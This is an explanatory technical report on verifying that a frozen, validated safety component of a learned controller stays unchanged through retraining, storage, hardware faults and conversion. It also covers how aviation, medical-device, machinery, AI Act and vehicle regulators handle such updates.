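An operator may have years of records from the old version and almost none from the new one. Discarding the old records wastes evidence, but counting them as tests of the new version assumes that the update did no harm. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is at least as good. It uses a conservative form of Bayesian reasoning, which assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

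For example, suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old version fails in at most one run in a million, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that they are wrong about either claim is at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new version also fails in at most one run in a million. More records from the old version could not raise this figure above 90%, because they would not reduce the 10% doubt about the update.

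Now suppose they want to be 95% sure that the new version fails in at most one run in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is an 85% chance that its failure rate is exactly one in a million and a 15% chance that it is just above one in 100,000. After n new runs without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

0.85(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.85(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.15(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 134,000 runs. Without the old evidence, the usual sample-size rule would require about 300,000.

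The saving depends on the 90% figure, which must be justified separately. A frozen filter and a careful change-impact analysis can help support it. But if the new task policy drives faster or on different roads, the old record is weaker evidence about that policy, and the engineers should lower the figure.

### Proofs for the software around the network

Engineers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a network, though this can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

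A learned controller contains a lot of ordinary software, including the code that compares the gap with v²/2a, switches to the fallback policy and keeps the task policy's program out of the filter's memory. Engineers have to repeat the proofs for this code only if it or its hardware changes, so the proofs remain valid after an update to the task policy's weights.

The proofs do not make neural networks easier to verify. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, and the number of cases a verifier may have to consider can double with every added unit. For a camera-based network, engineers also can't define precisely what to prove, because nobody can write a formula that identifies every image containing a pedestrian. A proof that the program running a network never reads the wrong memory can hold for any set of weights, including weights that make the car brake 5 m too late.

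## How can one check that the frozen part has not changed?

Validation results for a frozen safety component apply only to the exact parameter values that engineers tested. An integrity check shows whether the machine still uses those values. Engineers need several such checks because training scripts, memory faults and file conversions can alter the values in different ways. Even if every value matches, the component may no longer provide protection, as happened with the frozen alarm that stopped firing.

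### Weights that shrink during training

Training software first calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. A program called an optimiser then adjusts the weights. In PyTorch, a widely used training library, engineers can switch off the gradients for a block of weights, but this does not take the block off the optimiser's list. PyTorch's *torch.optim* (2025) explains that the optimiser works on whatever parameters engineers give it.

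An optimiser treats a gradient of zero differently from a missing gradient. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, it skips a weight that has no gradient but still takes a step when the gradient is zero. That step can change the weight through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly to discourage very large ones. PyTorch's *AdamW*, a common optimiser, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. The defaults are 0.001 and 0.01, so after 100,000 steps the fraction left is

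(1 − 0.001 × 0.01)^100,000 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a frozen weight of 8 turns an obstacle signal into a braking command of 8 m/s². After those 100,000 steps the weight is 2.9, so the same signal produces a command of only 2.9 m/s². A vehicle that starts braking at 20 m/s, 25 m from an obstacle, would therefore hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

Momentum can also move a frozen weight. AdamW averages recent gradients, so if engineers freeze a weight partway through training by setting its gradient to zero, the weight keeps moving in its old direction for a while. At the default settings, a weight that had been moving steadily would move about 0.009 further.

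Weight decay usually doesn't change a block that is frozen whole, because PyTorch by default deletes old gradients instead of setting them to zero, and the optimiser skips weights that have no gradient. The risk is greater when engineers freeze individual weights inside a block, as in the attempts to freeze safety weights in language models. PyTorch can switch off gradients only for a whole block, so engineers have to set the gradients of the frozen weights to zero themselves, and weight decay then still changes those weights along with the rest of the block. To prevent this, they can turn off weight decay for that block or write the saved values back after every step.

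### Averages that move while the weights stand still

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a signal x inside the network:

y = s·(x − μ)/σ + b.

The scale s and shift b are ordinary trainable parameters. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from running averages of the training data. By default, PyTorch moves each average 10% of the way towards the value for the latest batch.

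Suppose an alarm fires when y is above 1.5, with s = 1 and b = 0. During validation, μ was 5 and σ was 2, so an obstacle with a signal of 9 gave y = 2 and set off the alarm. Task training then moves to busier roads, where the average signal is 7. After seven batches, μ has reached 6.04 and the same obstacle gives y = 1.48, so the alarm does not fire, even though no trainable weight has changed.

Switching off gradients does not stop these updates. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* makes users responsible for putting the network into evaluation mode, in which it uses the stored averages without updating them. Evaluation mode does not freeze s and b, however, as an answer in the forum thread *Should I use model.eval() when I freeze BatchNorm layers to finetune?* points out. Engineers therefore need both settings. A safe procedure in PyTorch is:

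1. Save a copy of the validated component, including its running averages.
2. Switch off gradients for its parameters and leave them out of the list given to the optimiser.
3. Put the component into evaluation mode, and do so again whenever the script switches the whole controller to training mode.
4. After training, compare every stored number with the saved copy. Nothing should differ, even in the last digit.

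PyTorch classifies the running averages as "buffers", not parameters, as the thread *Layer.train() vs layer.eval() vs weight.requires_grad vs weight.grad = 0* notes. A script that compares only the parameters would therefore miss the change that silenced the alarm.

In Keras, another training library, the equivalent settings are `trainable = False` for the frozen network and `training=False` when the larger network calls it. Keras' *transfer learning* guide uses both. Old scripts need particular care because, according to Datumbox's *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken*, frozen layers kept updating their averages until version 2.1.3. That version stopped the updates, but frozen layers still used each batch's own mean and variance during training. A task policy would therefore have learned to work with a filter that behaved differently in service.

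### Hashes and signatures

After training, engineers have to store the component and deliver it to machines. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

Engineers should record the hash immediately after validation, before task training begins. A hash recorded after training will match the file with the shifted averages, so it can't reveal the shift. The frozen part also needs its own file or hash, because the hash of a file shared with the task policy changes with every update. Merging an adapter into the original weights makes a separate check impossible, since the file then contains only their sum, W₀ + BA.

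A hash stored next to the weights is of little use if whoever replaces the weights also replaces the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The person who approves the component signs the hash with a private key, and each machine checks the signature with the matching public key.

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a specification for signing models. The signing software hashes every file and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. One signature covers the whole manifest. Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, which is a service that links each signature to an identity. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking the model specifies whose signature to expect, so a valid signature from somebody else is not enough.

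A signature shows who approved the files, but not whether they are current. If engineers find a fault in version 3 and release version 4, the signature on version 3 remains valid. The machine therefore also needs a record of the oldest version it may accept.

### What to sign besides the weights

OpenSSF gives weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as examples of what a signature can cover. A safety filter depends on several other things that can change its decisions without altering a weight:

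| Item | Possible change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | From 0.1 to 0.2 | The filter allows actions with twice the estimated risk |
| Sensor scaling | Distances read 10% too long | The vehicle brakes at 22.7 m and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s |
| Normalisation averages | Mean moves from 5 to 6.04 | The alarm stays silent |
| Program code | The network runs in training mode | Some networks switch off units at random |
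| Compiler settings | Additions happen in a different order | Borderline decisions can change |

Signing all of this does not protect the inputs. Every hash will still match if the camera lens gets dirty, or if new perception software outside the signed files measures distances differently.

A hash also cannot distinguish a harmless conversion from a complete retraining. Engineers often quantise a network, storing its weights with fewer digits, to make it smaller or faster. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 in the 16-bit format, a change of roughly 0.02%. The network may behave almost exactly as before, but its hash will be completely different.

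The simplest solution is to convert the network before validating and freezing it. If the conversion has to come later, perhaps because the operator has bought different processors, the engineers need evidence about the new version's behaviour as well as a new hash.

### Faults in memory

Weights can also change after the machine has loaded them correctly, because radiation or a hardware fault can flip a bit in memory. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

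Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can locate such a fault. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with check bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each check bit covers the later positions whose binary form includes its own position number. With seven positions, for example, check bit 2 covers 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 5, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to repair. One more check bit over the whole group distinguishes a single flip, which the memory can repair, from two flips, which it can only detect. Three flips can look like one, and the memory may then change a correct bit.

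Operators of large computers see such faults regularly. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports 63,253 errors in one type of graphics processor on the supercomputer *Delta*, or one for every 67 hours that a node (one of the system's computers) ran. Of the errors that users' programs had not caused, 61% were memory errors that the hardware failed to contain. These figures may not apply to a vehicle's computer, but the way the processor contains an error would matter there too, because it stops the affected program. If that program is the safety filter, the vehicle needs a way to brake without it.

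Engineers can also build a check into the network's arithmetic. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) develops a code that detects and corrects errors in both stored weights and calculations, intended for uses such as Mars rovers and robots in radioactive areas. As a much simpler example of the principle, suppose a layer has two units with weights (2, −1) and (1, 3). Engineers add a third unit whose weights are the sums, (3, 2). For the input (0.6, 0.9), the first two outputs are 0.3 and 3.3, and the third is their sum, 3.6. If a fault changes the first unit's weight of 2 to 1, the first two outputs add up to 3.0, while the third is still 3.6.

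One can also rehash the weights in memory at regular intervals. This is easy for a small safety component. Nesti and colleagues' pole-balancing network has 769 parameters, which occupy about 3 kilobytes, so a computer could check them many times a second. A robot model with 7 billion parameters of 2 bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes. Hashing it at 1 gigabyte per second takes 14 seconds, during which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 280 m. The program also has to hash the copy that the processor uses, which may be in a different memory from the one into which the machine first loaded the weights.

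### Checks at startup and during use

Secure boot extends signature checking to all the software that a machine starts. A chip contains a small permanent program and a public key. The program uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software then checks the operating system, and the checks continue in the same way up to the controller and its weights.

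Remote attestation lets an operator check which software a distant machine has loaded. The operator sends the machine a random number, and a protected chip returns the number with hashes of that software, all signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The operator compares the hashes with the approved list. Because the number is new each time, the operator can tell a current report from an old one.

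Both methods normally show what the machine loaded, but not whether that has changed since. A delivery robot that runs for a month without restarting goes through secure boot only once. Someone may also deliberately corrupt the weights while the machine is running.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by checking weights whenever the processor reads them from memory. The method is designed for language models that store each weight in 4 bits. It hides a 36-bit check in the last bits of each group of 512 weights, so it needs little extra storage. The processor can start calculating once a group and the one after it have passed, but no result leaves the chip until a stronger check, covering 32 groups, has also passed.

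In hardware simulations with a half-billion-parameter model, the checks added 0.41% to the time for reading the weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design that stores its checks separately. Hiding the checks changes some weights slightly, and the models' average error at predicting text (their perplexity) rose by up to 0.4%. Engineers would therefore have to add the checks before validating the network. When a check fails, the chip discards the result, so here too the machine needs a fallback that works without the network.

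### Testing behaviour

Engineers cannot always compare weights, because a supplier may keep them secret or a conversion may have changed them all slightly. In such cases, engineers can store a set of inputs and the validated component's outputs, then run the same inputs later and look for differences in the outputs.

Ordinary recordings are a weak test because they can miss a changed weight. For example, an alarm might have weights (2, −1) and output its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. On an empty road, the input (0.2, 0.9) gives a sum of −0.5 and an output of 0. If the 2 drops to 1, the sum becomes −0.7 and the output is still 0. The outputs before and after the change would match on thousands of recordings of empty roads. A pedestrian who produces the input (0.6, 0.9) would reveal the fault, because the output falls from 0.3 to 0.

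*VerIDeep* (2018) introduced a way to construct more revealing inputs. A program adjusts an input until small changes in the weights have a large effect on the output. A single input cannot reveal changes to the weights of units it leaves inactive, so *VerIDeep* generates many and selects them one by one, each time taking the input that activates the most units that no selected input has yet activated.

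This worked less well on larger images. *FBI* (2022) tested 20 sensitive inputs per network, although the method's inventors had recommended only eight, and still could not distinguish the original from a version with half-precision weights. *FBI*'s own method needed at most two inputs and failed for only five of 35 networks, and only when the last layer had been pruned (some of its weights removed). Failing to detect a half-precision version is harmless if the operator allows that conversion. If the weights should be identical, a hash is a better test.

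Outputs can also differ even when the weights are identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add a layer's signals in different orders can therefore produce different results, though the difference is usually far smaller than in this example.

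Engineers can run the validated network on every approved processor, measure how much the outputs differ, and set a tolerance just above the largest difference. They should also compare decisions, because a tiny difference in output can change whether an action is blocked. For example, if the filter rejects risks above 0.1, a processor that calculates 0.0999 allows the action, while one that calculates 0.1001 blocks it.

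### Proving that two networks behave alike

A mathematical proof can show that the outputs of two networks differ by no more than a chosen limit for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has stored. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool called VeryDiff for this purpose.

Suppose the original network calculates 2x and the converted one 2.01x, for x between 0 and 1. A verifier that analyses them separately finds outputs of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.01, and can conclude only that the difference is between −2.01 and 2. VeryDiff tracks the difference itself, which is −0.01x and therefore between −0.01 and 0. For a layer with weights W₁ in one network and W₂ in the other, it can use

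W₁x₁ − W₂x₂ = (W₁ − W₂)x₁ + W₂(x₁ − x₂).

If the weights and incoming signals are nearly the same, both terms on the right are small. They are zero for two identical networks, and a worked example of this case in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a difference of exactly zero.

The group used VeryDiff to compare aircraft collision-avoidance networks with pruned versions. It proved 150 pairs equivalent within the limit and found a violation in 153. A leading general-purpose verifier proved 121 pairs equivalent and found a violation in 150, and it typically took 15 times as long on the problems both tools solved. Checking this kind of equivalence is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids the rapid growth in cases that limits other proofs about networks. VeryDiff's advantage also shrinks when the two networks' weights differ more.

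Nearly equal outputs can still lead to different decisions, and a pruned network rarely makes the same choice as the original on every input in a large range. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the same choice only where the original network is confident. This requirement seems less suitable for a safety filter, because it leaves out the borderline situations where a small change is most likely to matter.

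*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement differently, by proving that the outputs are close for at least a given share of inputs. An operator could distinguish a converted network that deviates for 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates for 10%, although both fail the strict test. The guarantee can be very conservative. In one small example, *SimCert* guarantees closeness for 23.6% of inputs and an older formula for 13.9%, while a direct calculation from the same bounds gives 78%. The share also counts all inputs equally, so the 0.5% that deviate could include every emergency.

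### Proofs for outsiders

A regulator or customer may want to know that an update did not change the safety component, while the manufacturer wants to keep the weights secret. A cryptographic commitment, a short published value similar to a hash with added randomness, helps with both because it fixes the weights without revealing them. If the manufacturer publishes a separate commitment for the frozen block and reuses it in every version, outsiders can see that the block is the same.

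More elaborate proofs are useful when a block is allowed to change within limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) develops *zero-knowledge proofs* for this, which let an outsider verify a claim about an update without seeing the weights. The claim can be that the update changed at most k weights, that it has the form of a low-rank adapter, or that its total size is below a limit.

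The check on the number of changed weights compares sums in which each weight is multiplied by a random number. Suppose the original weights are (2, −1), and the manufacturer changes them to (2, −1.5) but claims that the update left them alone. After the manufacturer has committed to both versions, the multipliers are chosen at random, say (3, 4). The original weights give 3·2 − 4·1 = 2 and the new ones give 3·2 − 4·1.5 = 0, which reveals the change. Multipliers of (3, 0) would have missed it, but the real method chooses from so many numbers that this almost never happens. The manufacturer proves that the two sums agree without disclosing either sum.

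The proofs are small and quick to check, but slow to produce. These are the costs for one block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights:

| Claim about the update | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At most 100 weights changed | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |
| Adapter of rank 8 or less | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| Total size below a limit | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
| Total size below a limit, general-purpose method | 0.2 KB | 3.2 ms | About 11 hours |

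The proof for all of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and it occupied 1.7 MB. If production time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the proof for a 7-billion-parameter robot model would take about six hours to produce on one core. The prototype only simulated part of the cryptography, so the times and proof size could be different in a finished system.

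In tests with updates that broke the declared limits, the proofs for changed weights and adapter rank each caught all 500 violations, and the proof for total size caught 498 of 500. The last result is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With 40 random sums and the stated error setting of 0.005, the formula rejects an update only if some sum exceeds 4.4 times the limit, so it would catch an update 1.5 times the permitted size in only about 13% of trials. The prototype may have used a stricter threshold, but there is no good basis for relying on this check until the discrepancy is resolved.

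The GPT-2 test also shows why outsiders should look closely at the limits. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with adapters on its attention layers, but other layers changed too, by 0.3 to 2.9 on their measure of size. The proof still passed because the limit for those layers was 3.0. If those layers had contained a frozen safety component, the proof would have passed even though the component had changed.

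These proofs do not show that the new weights are safe, since even a small adapter can suppress an alarm. They also do not show which weights a particular machine is running, so an operator would need remote attestation as well.

### Choosing a combination

If the filter is small and separate, comparing it with the original after training, checking it against a signed hash and hashing it frequently in memory take little effort and catch most accidental changes. If engineers convert the filter after validating it, they also need behavioural tests and equivalence proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the effort mainly when an outsider has to check limited changes to secret weights.

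| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a saved copy | Weight decay, momentum and shifted averages during training | Later changes |
| Signed hash | Any change to the signed files | Memory faults and unsigned settings |
| Secure boot and remote attestation | Unapproved software at startup | Changes after startup |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a group | Some larger faults, and a wrong file |
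| Regular hashing in memory | Lasting changes to the weights | Brief faults between checks, and calculation errors |
| Checks on every read (*SILK*) | Changes in memory before the processor uses the weights | Faults inside the processor |
| Stored inputs and outputs | Changes that affect the stored cases | Changes that affect only other cases |
| Equivalence proof | Differences above a limit within a range of inputs | Behaviour outside that range |
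| Zero-knowledge proof | Updates outside the declared limits | Harmful updates within the limits |

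## What do regulators require when a validated controller changes?

A manufacturer that can prove its safety filter is unchanged must still show that the updated machine is safe, because regulators in aviation, medicine, machinery and road transport all ask how a change affects the product. They differ in what they will accept in advance. US medical-device law lets a regulator authorise a series of future changes together. European aviation guidance has so far allowed only networks that have stopped learning. Under the EU's new machinery law, a frozen component may not need the outside assessment that a learning one would.

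### Aviation: frozen models only

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This guidance is not law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. It covers networks that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. It also leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. Most of the controllers in the experiments described so far learned by reinforcement, so they would fall outside the guidance even with every weight frozen.

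Aviation engineers grade each item of software or hardware by the worst failure it could contribute to, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples at levels C and D only, and networks trained on unlabelled data at level D only. It also rules out lowering the level of an item inside a machine-learning component. A filter that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground would probably rank at A or B, so EASA would not yet accept a learned one, even if it had been thoroughly tested and frozen.

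EASA does describe a design close to Simplex, in which a monitor can hand over from the network to a traditional backup system. The applicant has to assess this safety net too, and may have to show that it is independent of the network. The safety net can make up for gaps in the evidence about how the network learned or why it gives a particular answer, but not for a missing safety assessment.

Before reusing a trained model, the applicant has to assess what the reuse affects, including whether the old and new operating conditions match. EASA then distinguishes four kinds of change and lists which evidence an applicant can carry over:

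| Evidence | New location, such as another airport | New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | New training software | New onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Mostly new | New | Mostly reused | Mostly reused |
| Training and testing of the model | Mostly new | New | New | Reused |
| Running the model on the aircraft's computer | Mostly new | New | New | New |

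Staged training is meant for further training to do the same job better, which is not among these changes. The nearest case in the paper is transfer learning, in which engineers retrain a network for a new or related task while its early layers stay frozen. Even with those layers frozen, all the objectives for training the model, testing it and running it on the aircraft apply again, although the applicant can take some credit for earlier work on explaining the original model's behaviour.

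EASA gives the example of freezing the early layers by setting their gradients to zero before training. Weight decay can still change these layers, so an applicant who followed the example literally would need to check after training that they had not changed.

After approval, EASA expects organisations to collect data in service and look for trends that erode safety margins. This monitoring could reveal problems that a version history would not, such as worn brakes.

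### Learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in its 2024 roadmap, which separates "learned" AI, whose training is finished, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA will first approve static models, which are not updated after deployment. NASA's F-15 programme similarly introduced a fixed network first.

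The FAA prefers to work out its requirements on real projects. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaced a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot was free to ignore it, so it ranked at level D. Collins submitted three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design and the conditions it was meant for
- the training data and the training procedure
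- test results for the trained network.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. They recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", which the FAA usually uses for questions its rules don't cover. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only one component of a larger system.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is uneasy about standards that focus on how developers work. It would rather see measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input shifts slightly. This approach seems well suited to a frozen component, because the network used in flight is the one engineers measured, but poorly suited to a network that changes after the measurements. Even for a static network, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis when the network moves to a different onboard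 computer, and the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

### Aviation rules still in draft

Much of this regulation is unfinished. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. The FAA's agreement on the Collins network is in slight tension with that claim, but a case-by-case agreement is not a general process that the next applicant can follow.

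In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, the first step in turning its guidance into rules. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open to comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. If the final version keeps that scope, EASA's guidance will for the first time cover staged training as researchers practise it.

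Industry is writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. The FAA and EASA usually rely on shared standards like this one to recognise each other's approvals. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

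### Medical devices: authorising changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began from a similar position. In a 2019 discussion paper, it described a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes as it learns. The learning algorithms the FDA had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked.

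A manufacturer that locks its algorithm may still need a review when it changes the algorithm. For devices cleared through the FDA's common 510(k) route, a manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. Retraining a locked algorithm and locking it again can meet that test as easily as letting it adapt. The practical difference is that the manufacturer of a locked algorithm chooses when to make a change that may need clearance.

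That made improvement slow, since a company might have to go back to the FDA for every significant retraining. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. FDA guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

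1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same change or each will adapt to its own site.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test the result and release the update. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
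3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The plan has to be specific. A manufacturer can't reserve a general right to "improve performance", because the FDA couldn't judge in advance whether the tests were adequate. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA's 2019 paper includes a hypothetical example from intensive care. Software analyses signals from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain it on data from real use, and plans from the start to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. (The paper used older names for the first two parts of the plan, and the separate impact assessment came later.)

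To see how a protocol might decide such a case, suppose it requires 95% confidence that the new version detects at least 93% of emergencies. The retrained software detects 1,880 of 2,000 recorded emergencies, or 94%, and gives far fewer false alarms. The lower confidence limit is roughly

0.94 − 1.645 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000) ≈ 0.931,

so the update just passes. If the manufacturer had tested only 500 emergencies and detected the same 94%, the limit would be about 0.923, and the update would fail. The FDA does not prescribe these figures, but a protocol has to settle such things before anybody has seen the new version's results.

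In the paper's other scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it happens. Doctors might find this very useful, but the plan did not cover it, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA. A prediction supports different decisions from an alarm about a patient who is already unstable, and the tests for false alarms don't show whether the predictions are reliable.

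Section 515C also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer that trains a controller in stages therefore can't sell a device that falls short of that standard on the promise that later learning will fix it.

A frozen safety part can make the plan easier to write. In an insulin pump, for example, a learned policy might choose each dose while a fixed limit caps the total over any few hours. If the planned changes affect only the policy, the impact assessment can rely on the cap to prevent the worst overdoses. But the cap doesn't prevent underdosing, so the manufacturer still has to test the whole pump. The FDA authorises the plan for a device, and it has no lighter procedure for devices with a frozen safety part.

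### Machinery: what counts as "self-evolving"?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to legally distinguishing frozen components from learning ones.

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. For a short list of products, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. That list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such a system built in, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

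A component that learned in the factory and cannot change after sale is harder to classify, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a literal reading, the component is not on the list, because its behaviour no longer evolves. But it could be argued that the component still belongs there, because the Regulation's recitals give dependence on data and opacity among the reasons for the outside assessment, and freezing a network does not make it less opaque.

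The literal reading seems stronger, because the words "self-evolving" would add nothing if every component trained by machine learning counted. But if this reading is wrong, a manufacturer that relied on it would have sold machinery without a compulsory assessment, so it would be sensible to ask a notified body first. Oddly, the literal reading could also let a poorly tested frozen filter avoid outside assessment while requiring it for a carefully bounded filter that adjusts itself for worn brakes.

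The component has to meet the Regulation's safety requirements whether or not it is frozen, and several of them concern software changes. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must record evidence of any intervention in that software. The log of safety-software versions uploaded after sale has to remain available for five years. If a machine evolves, its control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the ways it is meant to evolve.

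Under the Regulation, a change after sale needs a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either adding guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or taking extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

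Suppose a factory retrains a robot arm to move faster, a change the manufacturer had not planned. If the change puts people nearby at greater risk, and the factory has to add a light curtain and rewire the safety controls to use it, the modification is substantial. The factory then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment. If the existing safety filter, kept frozen during retraining, already handles the higher speed, the factory needs no new protection, so the modification is not substantial and the factory does not take on those duties. The factory still needs a risk assessment to know which case applies.

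### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, also uses the term "substantial modification" but sets a lower threshold for it. A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties.

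Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes. This approach resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act has no equivalent of the plan's three parts, so providers have less guidance on how specific to be.

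The provision mentions only systems that continue to learn. A provider that freezes its controller, retrains it each year and releases the new version has to rely on the general definition, which also excludes planned changes, so the outcome should usually be the same. No provision makes a change insubstantial because the safety part is locked. Locking it can only help the provider show that the change did not affect compliance.

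Under the AI Act as published in 2024, an AI safety component in machinery counts as high-risk if machinery law requires an outside assessment. If being frozen keeps a component off the Machinery Regulation's list, the component could therefore also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, through their own sectors' rules, which is why EASA is writing its own AI specifications.

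Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Either set of dates may have been superseded, so anyone planning an update will need the latest consolidated text.

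### Road vehicles: approving the update process

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software changes made after approval. The authority audits the manufacturer's procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, called its *software update management system*, rather than approving every update. It then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

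For each update, the manufacturer must determine which other systems depend on the software being changed and whether the update affects anything covered by a type approval. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can release the update. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or grant a new one before the update is released.

Manufacturers track a vehicle's software with identifiers called RXSWINs, where X is the number of a UN regulation. The identifier for steering software, for example, is R79SWIN because Regulation 79 covers steering. Each identifier represents all the software that contributes to approval under its regulation, which may be spread over several of the vehicle's computers. It has to change when an update leads to an extended or new approval, and an inspector can read it from the vehicle electronically.

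An RXSWIN, unlike a hash, can be the same for two vehicles with slightly different software, if the manufacturer judged that the differences did not matter for the approval. The Regulation therefore also requires the manufacturer to record the exact software versions and data for checking their integrity, and to protect updates against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

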